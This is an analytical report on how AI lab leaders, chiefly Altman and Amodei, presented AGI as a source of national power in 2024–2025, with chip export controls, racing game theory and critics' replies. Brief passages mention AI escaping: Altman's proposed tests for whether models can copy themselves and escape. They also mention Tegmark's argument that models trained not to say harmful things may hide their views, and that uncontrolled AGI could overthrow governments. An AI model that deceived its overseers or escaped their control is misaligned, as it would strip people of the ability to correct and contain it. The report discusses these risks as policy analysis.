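# How AI lab leaders presented AGI as a source of national power, 2024–2025

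## Background: AGI, the labs, chip controls and the proposals of 2023

Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the heads of the leading AI companies published op-eds, essays and policy papers that tied advanced AI to the power of states. Most of them had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do essentially all the cognitive tasks people can. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI, and asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for international scientific cooperation. All three run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, so each was advising governments on a matter in which his firm had a large stake.

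### What AGI means

The term "AGI" is older than the labs that made it famous, and its link to national power goes back at least to 1997. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested it for the title of a book, and that Mark Gubrud turned out to have used it already in 1997, when writing about nanotechnology and international security. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites Gubrud's definition in its overview *AGI*. He wrote that AGI would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence.

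Later definitions moved away from the military. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and put ChatGPT on the lowest. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), they reserved a higher level, "Competent AGI", for what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed measuring AI against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using a psychological theory of human abilities. François Chollet had earlier objected to tests of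 this general kind. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he thought that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data.

A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting another. It could outperform people at most paid work, for example, and still earn its owners far less than $100 billion if competitors sold something similar. When researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4, supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions without saying so. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many of the definitions come from the AI companies themselves.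 It also reports a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI.

This is a practical problem for arguments about national power. A government that hears that a rival may "get to AGI first" does not know what event to watch for, or whether it has already happened.

### The companies and their chips

OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which owns Facebook and for years released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Until 2025, Alexandr Wang led Scale AI, a supplier of training data to the labs and a contractor to the US military.

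The labs all depend on compute, the computing power needed to train and run a model, which comes mostly from specialised chips. METR explains that language models have improved substantially through better algorithms and through scaling, which means training with more compute, data and parameters. Of these, compute is the easiest for a government to control, because data and algorithms can be emailed across borders, while advanced chips are physical goods that few firms can design and fewer can manufacture.

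On 7 October 2022, well before the lab heads wrote their essays, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules restricting China's access to advanced computing chips, parts for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The bureau summarised them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories that could make logic chips with advanced transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips past set limits. Officials gave military reasons (weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous systems) and cited surveillance and human rights abuses. They also spoke of staying ahead. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) noted that the bureau, in briefing the public, borrowed National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's phrase about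 aiming to "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

The first rules identified a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer, legally sold China chips that stayed under that limit. Export Compliance Daily names them as the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) sets out the revision of 17 October 2023, which dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density.

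CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains how the new test works. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how many operations a chip can perform per second. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A chip for datacenters needs a full licence if

- its TPP is 4,800 or more, or
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

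A small modern chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres, for example, has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a licence even though its TPP is far below 4,800. An older chip with the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 2.5 and is not controlled. The density threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips to match a few forbidden ones.

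The 2022 chip controls covered China and Macau. The revision added 43 more countries, though officials would normally approve licences for many of them, and applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Chinese firms could still rent time on advanced chips from cloud companies, including American ones, and CSET thought it an open question whether the controls would slow China's military use of AI. By then the bureau was explicitly worried about chips that could train frontier models for warfare. American policy in 2023 therefore already treated leading AI models as relevant to national power, regardless of what the lab heads were saying, and later governments kept revising the rules.

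### Framing, and how to test a text

A framing is a choice of what to present a technology as, such as a weapon, an industry or a science. It makes some policies look natural and others easy to overlook. For example, if politicians in Europe present Russian gas as a commodity, the questions are about price, contract length and pipeline capacity, which traders and engineers can mostly settle. The question becomes how fast to stop buying if politicians present the gas as dependence on a hostile state. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, draws on research on EU-Russia relations to argue that the difference lies in how politicians categorise an issue. The gas trade continued for years while already poor relations on security worsened.

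Scholars of international relations call the second presentation securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Its success, Max points out, depends on whether firms, publics and policymakers accept the description. Calling this securitization does not mean that the threat is imaginary. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut its gas deliveries, people who had treated gas as a security problem looked much wiser than those who had treated it as a commodity.

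To judge a text's argument, one has to look beyond its framing and check its factual premises, such as how far behind China is or how much chips matter, and then whether the policy follows from them. If compute decides who leads, for example, export controls might slow China down. But whether Washington should subsidise a particular company's datacenters also depends on what private investors would do on their own.

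It is also worth checking what the writer stands to gain. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI benefits companies and investors, since nobody can verify a promise about an undefined future, and that talk of an arms race presents AGI developers as strategic assets. Such interests are a good reason for suspicion, but they cannot show that a claim is false. A writer can also have an interest without owning shares. Altman told senators in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI, yet his company still needed capital, chips and tolerable rules.

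### What the lab heads asked of governments in 2023

In 2023 the lab heads spoke to governments mainly about danger. In February, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* expressed hope for a "global conversation" on how to govern AGI and share its benefits fairly. It also cited a clause in the company's charter about helping other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, in late-stage AGI development.

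On 16 May Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific safety tests, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and outside experts would audit the results. The licences were meant for models developed on the way to AGI, and he did not think the models of the day needed them. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of compute that goes into a model, but he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. The scheme would have bound OpenAI but also protected it from rivals that could not afford to comply, although Altman wanted smaller companies and open-source projects left alone.

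Senator Dick Durbin doubted that an American agency could do much about AI from abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. He argued that American power over the chip supply chain could let the US set common standards that other countries would need to join. The Commerce Department was using the same power to hold China back. When Senator Lindsey Graham turned to warfare, Altman called it "very far out of my area of expertise", and said "we shouldn't allow" drones that choose their own targets.

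In the opening statement of his testimony, however, Altman called it essential to develop powerful AI "with democratic values in mind" and concluded that American leadership was critical. When he later spoke of democratic AI, he was putting more emphasis on a view he had already expressed.

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, and thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing collectively to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" with authority over any effort above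 a threshold of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put them into law.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the IAEA tracks nuclear material, which is hard to produce, and inspects states that have agreed to inspection, while software is easy to copy. The three authors answered that an inspectorate could track compute and energy use, which is sensible for very large training runs, but they did not discuss what would happen if a major power refused to take part. They also argued against stopping altogether, because they thought a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. But an enforceable cap on the growth of AI would need much of the same surveillance.

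They named no country and described no race between nations, which matters for the comparison with 2024. They wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide" on the limits for AI systems. Within one week, OpenAI's chief executive had therefore invoked democracy both as a set of values that America should lead in promoting and as a procedure open to everyone.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a Russian research director. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted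 that Meta's leaders had not signed.

This was close to securitization, except that the signatories presented AI as a threat to the survival of humanity, Americans and Chinese alike, rather than of one nation. Readers could take the comparison with nuclear war as a case for treaties at least as readily as for arsenals. The sentence contained no policy proposal, though, and we can learn much less about Amodei and Hassabis from their signatures than about Altman from his long testimony. Hassabis also made international proposals of his own that year.

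### The texts of 2024 and 2025

Several of the later texts do not use the term AGI. Altman writes only of "AI" in his op-ed, and Amodei avoids the term, preferring "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This report groups the texts together because of the capabilities they describe and their conclusions about states.

- July 2024: Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI
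- July 2024: Zuckerberg's letter in defence of open models
- October 2024: Amodei's essay proposing an "entente" of democracies
- January 2025: Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and chip export controls
- January 2025: Wang's public appeal to the US government about an "AI war"
- 2025: OpenAI's policy proposals to the US government
- 2024–2025: Hassabis's public calls for international scientific cooperation

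## Altman's July 2024 op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI

On 25 July 2024 the Washington Post published an op-ed by Sam Altman, *Who will control the future of AI?*, which opens with a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI, spread its benefits and widen access to it. In the other, governments and movements with different values use AI to keep and expand their power. "There is no third option", Altman wrote. He thought America was ahead but could not count on staying there.

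Altman compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected the next advances to bring a decisive period in human history. He had made larger claims in 2023, when he wrote about superintelligence and signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In the op-ed, he mentioned safety only in general terms, and the danger he described came from governments rather than from AI itself.

Altman's two futures differ both in who leads in AI and in what the leader does with it. In one, Americans lead and share it, and in the other, authoritarians lead and hoard it. He did not discuss the possibility that American companies could lead and keep most of the benefits for themselves or their government, or that Chinese companies could give their models away, as they have since done.

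### The evidence about Russia and China

Altman argued that authoritarian governments want to lead in AI. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world", and China's aim of leading by 2030.

Putin made the remark in September 2017, in a talk to mark the start of the Russian school year. David Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) that Putin also told the students a monopoly on AI would be strongly undesirable, and promised that Russia would share its know-how with the world if it became the leader. Altman presented the remark as a dark warning about winning a race. Whether or not Putin's promise was sincere, his full comments were closer to an argument that no country should win. The remark is also not evidence about whether Russia could take the lead.

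The evidence on China is better. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued an AI development plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The planners wanted China to reach world-leading levels by 2030 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). So Altman summarised the goal correctly. In DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, the translators warned that the plan was full of vague and grandiose ambitions, as such documents usually are, but also found real signals in it. The planners admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

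They also wrote that other developed countries were already treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, a reason for wanting to lead that Altman's readers would recognise. Wanting to lead does not distinguish an authoritarian government from a democratic one, so Altman's case depends on how each would behave if it led.

### What Altman expected authoritarian governments to do

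Altman predicted that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on the scientific, health, educational and other benefits of AI. For the models themselves, this has turned out to be wrong. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The 2017 plan had already hinted at this openness by including "open-source and open" among its basic principles. A company's decision to release a model is not government policy, and Beijing could still stop such releases. But giving models away can also win influence. Later in the op-ed, Altman recommended making open-source models available to developers in partner countries because it would strengthen America's advantage.

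His other predictions applied only if authoritarian governments took the lead. They would then force American and other companies to share user data, and use AI to spy on their own citizens or build new cyberweapons. Altman did not explain how better AI would let a government force a foreign company to share data. Governments usually do this through laws and threats to close their markets, neither of which requires advanced AI.

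Altman could have cited stronger evidence on surveillance. The Chinese planners hoped that AI would detect "group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and called its role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. But a police force does not need the world's best model to watch its own population, so Chinese citizens may live under much the same surveillance whether American companies stay a year ahead or Chinese companies take the lead. Of the harms Altman listed, cyberweapons give other countries the clearest reason to care who leads, because an attacker with better AI than the defender may find flaws that the defender has missed.

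### What he asked the state to do

Altman addressed four requests to America's "public and technology sectors" together, so it is hard to tell which tasks he meant for the government.

Altman first called for AI firms to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training data from hackers, and for the government to work with them to develop defences as quickly as possible. This makes sense, since anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. A few weeks earlier, as Jason Ma noted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (2024), OpenAI had appointed the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone to its board's new safety and security committee. But Altman asked for a partnership, not a security standard that the government would enforce. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* relayed a criticism from the AI researcher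 Melanie Mitchell, who found it ironic that Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies but not about AI companies stealing it from the people who created it.

Altman next turned to infrastructure, which he called "destiny". He wanted policymakers to work with companies to build far more datacenters and power plants, and to invest in training researchers and engineers. He argued that America had long dominated the internet, and now led in AI, because it laid fibre-optic and coaxial cable early. But South Korea led the world in household broadband in the early 2000s without becoming the centre of the internet industry, so cables were at most one condition among several. Altman named no sum and did not say how the state and investors would split the cost. Mitchell pointed out that he also did not mention the climate, although AI uses immense amounts of electricity.

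Under the heading of "commercial diplomacy", Altman asked for clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment. The government would also decide which chips, training data and code American companies could place in datacenters abroad, and which might be too sensitive to leave the country. Altman asked only for clarity about how the United States would apply export controls, though GZERO Media read this as a call for additional ones. A company that plans to build datacenters abroad benefits from clear rules even if they are fairly strict. Altman expected America's lead to attract more countries into its coalition, and said that exporting AI meant exporting the values the technology upholds.

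Guarding model weights conflicts somewhat with giving partners open-source models. A company can do both by keeping its best model secret and releasing a weaker one, but OpenAI was not yet doing so in July 2024. Its gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open-weight models in years, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company did release its models, published a defence of openness in the same week as Altman's op-ed.

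Altman's last request was for new ways to set global norms on AI. He proposed no binding rule on the labs, although fourteen months earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that could license OpenAI's models. He also didn't call for military superiority. He mentioned weapons only once, as something authoritarian governments might build, and the lead he wanted was in models, datacenters and trade.

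Altman did give governments a large role in the op-ed. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, scored it and 13 other texts by AI executives and investors for excessive trust in technology. He took a weighted count, per 1,000 words, of sentences that, for example, present technology as the engine of progress, and subtracted a similar count of sentences that acknowledge risks or propose remedies other than technology. The op-ed was rated moderately trusting, and Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, from later the same year, extremely trusting. The scores depend on Pérez-Urbina's own coding, but the two texts clearly differ. The essay presents prosperity as a result of technological progress, while the op-ed makes it depend on governments making the right choices.

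### Global norms and the missing third option

Altman wrote that setting norms for AI would require the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He also wanted a role for the global south. He mentioned three possible designs:

- an agency akin to the IAEA, which he now called "just one potential model"
- a network of national AI safety institutes, such as those in Japan and Britain, with a fund to help countries that accept "democratic AI protocols" expand their computing capacity
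- a body like ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

These institutions would do very different jobs and treat China differently. An inspectorate would be of little use without China. A fund for countries that accept democratic protocols would presumably exclude China, and would reward other countries for joining the American side. An ICANN for AI could include everyone, but it would have almost no power over what its members built.

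ICANN is the strangest choice of the three. Altman described its core mission as maximising access to the internet in support of a democratic global community. Its bylaws, in *Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, give it the much narrower task of keeping the internet's system of names and numbers stable and secure. They forbid it to regulate the services that use those names, or their content, and state that it holds no regulatory authority from any government. The US government set ICANN up this way so that the private sector would lead instead of governments, according to *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) by NTIA, the American agency that oversaw ICANN. NTIA partnered with ICANN in 1998 and planned to let their last contract expire on 1 October 2016.

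The arrangement works largely because everyone gains from a single list. If two organisations could both own the same domain name, neither could rely on receiving its visitors, so even rivals want one coordinator. AI safety rules don't give labs the same incentive to cooperate. A lab that skips an expensive test can release its model sooner, and the model works just as well without an entry in any global register. Someone therefore has to make labs comply, which ICANN has no experience of doing. In *A critical and timely question*, Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, calls it "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator. She does think a registry under ICANN could hold the owners of AI agents to transparency and liability rules, though she discloses that she advises a group applying to run one.

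ICANN also does not serve as an instrument of the democracies. According to Georgia Tech, Milton Mueller, a long-time observer of internet governance, thinks it has been neutral since it became independent. It refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine.

The IAEA analogy was much less prominent in the op-ed than in May 2023, when Altman and his co-authors proposed an inspectorate for the largest AI projects. Scripps News' *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make AI dangerous* reported that he repeated the call by video at a summit in Dubai in February 2024. In May 2024, he told a podcast that frontier systems would be able to cause significant global harm in the "not-so-distant future" and that an international agency should check them, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'*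 (2024). The op-ed, published eleven weeks later, gave the idea half a sentence and did not mention inspections or a threshold.

Altman still supported international oversight in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and might do so through a body like the IAEA, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. NDTV's *Sam Altman, At Delhi Summit, Shares One Thing He Agrees With Others* (2026) also quoted him as saying that centralising AI in "one company or country could lead to ruin". That warning is hard to reconcile with the op-ed unless America's lead is small or America shares its technology. The American government was more interested in trade. Brookings (2026) found that its officials at the summit promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models, while Washington opposed formal structures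 for governing AI globally.

Taken literally, Altman's two-way choice between democratic and authoritarian AI is inconsistent with his call to engage with China. If the United States and China can agree on safety norms, there is a third option, in which rival systems both have advanced AI under some common rules. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) helps to place this option by setting out the usual argument for racing as a game between two countries. Each gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

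Mutual restraint is a possible outcome of this game, but it is hard to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the game as a description of AI because they think it leaves out the catastrophic risks of racing, which the winner would also face. They also argue that countries can influence whether their rivals race, through cooperation or careful deterrence. The dialogue Altman recommended is one way to try to influence a rival.

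A defender of Altman could reply that he meant a more modest claim, that America will get better rules if it negotiates while it is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while competing hard, so a country can consistently want both a lead and a dialogue. This seems to me the most charitable reading, and quite a plausible position. But it would still need to be clear what China would gain by accepting rules from a country that intends to stay ahead, and Altman did not explain that.

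### Whom a lead would protect

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count Altman among those who think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. They point out that the case for racing normally assumes the winner gets a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, and they doubt that being first would provide one. Altman did not claim in the op-ed that it would, and he did not say how large a lead America needed or how long it had to last.

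Even a modest lead could plausibly bring some benefits to democracy. Hospitals and election offices are safer if their defenders have better AI than their attackers, and a small democracy that can buy American models has less need to depend on China. But these benefits depend on the leading companies giving defenders good access and the American government offering allies terms they can trust. Altman asked for a coalition of "like-minded countries" without saying how democratic a member had to be. None of his four requests would stop an American government from using the same technology to watch its own citizens.

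Altman's proposals are more certain to benefit companies than democracy. The Next Web observed that exporting American AI to friendly states is "also a fair description of OpenAI's addressable market". More datacenters, government help with security and clear export rules would help OpenAI even if they did nothing for democracy.

Altman has not used the word "democratic" consistently. In the op-ed, he wrote that democratic AI was ahead because America's political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build. In this sense, a model is democratic because of where it was made, even if voters have no say over it. In 2023 he had wanted people around the world to decide on the limits of AI systems, and by 2026 he was again using the word in something like that sense. He wrote in a blog post that "we have to work within the democratic process", according to Platformer's *Sam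 Altman's second thoughts*, and Axios reported that he wanted any tools for slowing AI development to be controlled by government rather than one company.

### The replies and the charge of self-interest

Altman promoted the op-ed in an interview that Axios published the same day, titled *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*. He said he was grateful for what the White House and Congress were doing but did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". He wanted state governments to do more about datacenters, power, water and manufacturing. He also said that the next president would have to make substantial decisions about AI, and that OpenAI would work with whoever won in November.

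The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for safety requirements, replied within hours with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). In it, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware". Green-Lowe said Altman wanted investments that would benefit his business and offered only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. This criticism is harsh but mostly right. Altman did name real institutions, but none of his suggestions would have required any lab to do anything by any date.

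GZERO Media thought the op-ed implied that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. It quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought Altman wanted to make AI a "national champion". Bade said every emerging technology sector tells the government that it is essential to American power and therefore deserves subsidies. GZERO Media also wondered whether Altman had become more specific because the presidential race had turned into a toss-up, but offered no evidence beyond the timing.

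The journalist Robert Wright (2025) later made the charge more generally in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, arguing that describing China as a grave peril is a smart way for a big AI company to win subsidies and hold off regulation. By then, such language was common in Washington and beyond OpenAI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar statements from Vice President JD Vance and Google.

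The best answer to the charge is that OpenAI's interests and the country's can coincide. If compute determines which country leads in AI, America needs the same power plants and datacenters that OpenAI needs. The Center for AI Policy, which sold no models and was not fond of Altman, still agreed with him about security and export rules. Wright's explanation also does not fit well with Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he called American leadership critical but also asked senators to license companies like OpenAI.

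That answer covers the datacenters and the security, but it does not explain why the July 2024 op-ed left out licences. Altman had called for an international agency as recently as May, so he may have chosen to use a short op-ed for other points. Even so, he was asking the government to help build up his industry, and that was a natural time to say what the industry would accept in return. For instance, Congress could have offered faster permits for power plants and datacenters to labs that passed the safety tests he had proposed in 2023.

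## Amodei's entente strategy, October 2024

In October 2024, less than three months after Altman's op-ed, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the good that powerful AI could do. Most of it concerns curing diseases, improving mental health and lifting poor countries out of poverty. The part called "Peace and governance" contains a plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and use the lead to win over or outmatch everyone else. Unlike Altman, who had also wanted a coalition, Amodei called for it to have military superiority.

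### A technology that helps both sides

Amodei saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, though he was much more confident about its benefits for health. A scientist who uses AI to design a malaria vaccine has no human opponent using AI to stop the vaccine from working, while a dissident who uses AI to organise a protest may face police who use it to find the organisers. Amodei even suspected that AI would help autocrats more, because it improves propaganda and surveillance. He recalled the failed hopes that trade would liberalise China and that the internet would weaken dictators.

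Altman had written that exporting AI meant exporting the values it upholds. Amodei argued that the outcome depended on who had the advantage when powerful AI arrived, so democracies had to be able to set the terms.

The premise that AI helps both sides does not by itself show that democracies need dominance, because they could perhaps protect themselves by keeping level with their rivals. Amodei's case for dominance also depends on his aim of preventing human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. Parity might deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, for example, but it would not help a dissident in Beijing.

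### How the strategy would work

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy" and described it as his current best guess. It has six steps.

1. The coalition secures its own supply chain for AI, including chips and the equipment to make them.
2. Its companies scale quickly, training more capable models before their rivals can.
3. Its governments block or delay adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, a step for which Amodei argued at length in January 2025.
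4. The coalition uses its lead in AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries if they support its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
6. As other countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until their best option is to stop competing with the democracies, take the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

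Amodei thought that even a temporary lead might be enough, but only if the coalition turns it into a lasting advantage before the lead ends. That could be difficult, because armies also need factories, energy, trained soldiers and time to test weapons. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei stressed that factors other than intelligence limit how fast AI can change the world. A coalition that is six months ahead in models may therefore not be six months ahead in drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei's later writing, asking how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination and why manufacturing, logistics and alliances get little attention.

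The entente would share AI's benefits with other countries in exchange for political support, and those benefits could be enormous. As a "dream scenario", Amodei imagined developing economies growing by 20% a year, which would take sub-Saharan Africa from a GDP of about $2,000 per person to roughly China's level within a decade. But in the same part of the essay he said that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI did little for poor countries, and that every human being was owed dignity and equality. He did not say whether a poor country that refused to support the coalition would still get the malaria vaccine. Providing it anyway would give countries less reason to support the coalition, but withholding it would be the failure he warned about.

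Amodei compared the offer to "Atoms for Peace", the programme that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. The United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and research if they promised not to build weapons with it. The comparison is apt, but parts of it weaken Amodei's case. India took the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada and the United States had helped it build for peaceful purposes. Sharing the technology could win the United States friends, but it didn't persuade the Soviet Union, its main rival, to give up. The Soviet Union built its own bombs and exported its own reactors.

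Amodei hoped that, if the strategy worked, it would lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the democracies without an equal rival, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was arguing that liberal democracy had triumphed for good. Amodei admitted that it had not, but he hoped AI superiority would make the democracies' advantage last this time and that freedom would then spread within countries too. Democracies could offer people everywhere information and AI services that autocrats could not block. He imagined dissidents carrying in their pockets an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

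The strategy would require close cooperation between AI companies, which have the models, and democratic governments, which have the armies and the power to restrict exports. Amodei did not explain who would decide if they disagreed, for instance, over whether the military could use a model for a task its developer considered wrong. He also had an interest in the plan, since it gave Anthropic a patriotic reason to keep scaling its models.

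### The RAND paper

Amodei wrote in a footnote that a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation with long-standing ties to the military, was titled "entente strategy" and set out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title by December 2026.

The closest match to the paper in the footnote came out two months after the essay, from other publishers, and nothing shows that they are the same paper. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, was one of its four authors. According to the Hoover Institution, it called for a historic partnership between government and companies and three circles of international cooperation: core members of a coalition defence, countries that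 produce AI, and everyone worried about the risks. This overlaps with Amodei's plan, but the emphasis is on discovering and countering what enemies could do with AI.

RAND researchers have since taken several approaches. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible types of American strategy and looks for steps that would make sense under any of them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for avoiding disaster on the way to AGI through resilience and better defences, and explicitly says it is not a strategy for winning the race. The entente is therefore best treated as Amodei's own proposal. His footnote lends it little support, because outsiders cannot check the argument it refers to.

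### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group also studies AI safety, replied within days in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the entente would harm American security whatever one thinks of China. If the West scales quickly, he wrote, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He called this a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either reaches the finish line, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser.

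Tegmark saw the pursuit of AGI as a suicide race because researchers were closer to building it than to controlling it. Forecasters had come to expect AGI much sooner, while controlling it had proved harder than many expected. Developers mostly trained models not to say harmful things, which Tegmark compared to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and considered research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

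If Tegmark is right, Amodei's plan fails at "scale quickly", well before the coalition can use military superiority or offer to share AI's benefits, because a coalition gains nothing from superior AI it cannot control. Amodei did not deny the danger. But he began the section "Peace and governance" by supposing that the hopes in the earlier parts of his essay had come true, then recommended a speed that could make this less likely. His plan requires the coalition to move quickly and still keep control of its AI, and he did not try to show in that section that it could.

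Tegmark was less convincing about China. One of the readers who debated the article with him pointed out that even if Western racing makes China race, Western restraint would not necessarily make China stop.

### The tool-AI alternative

Tegmark proposed that countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defined as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. His examples were medical research, self-driving cars and even existing military AI. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft, and developers would have to prove that they met them. The standards would be quantitative, and Tegmark cited the limits on jet engine failures (below 0.0001% per hour) and nuclear meltdowns (below 0.0001% per year). AGI would stay off the market until someone could give a comparable guarantee. The rules would also cover its development, because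 the danger could arise before any sale.

He thought this could begin without a treaty. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has an interest in letting a company build something that could overthrow it, so each would restrict AGI at home for its own sake. The two could then press the rest of the world to follow.

Readers raised several good objections:

- Tegmark's definition assumes the answer. If "tool AI" just means AI that people can control, the advice to build only tool AI amounts to advice to build AI safely. It is easy to classify a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but not a general assistant that writes code and runs errands.
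- Someone could use a controllable tool to help build an AI that is not controllable. Tegmark answered that the standards would also have to limit very capable assistants.
- A government could enforce strict standards for consumer products while building AGI in a secret military project.
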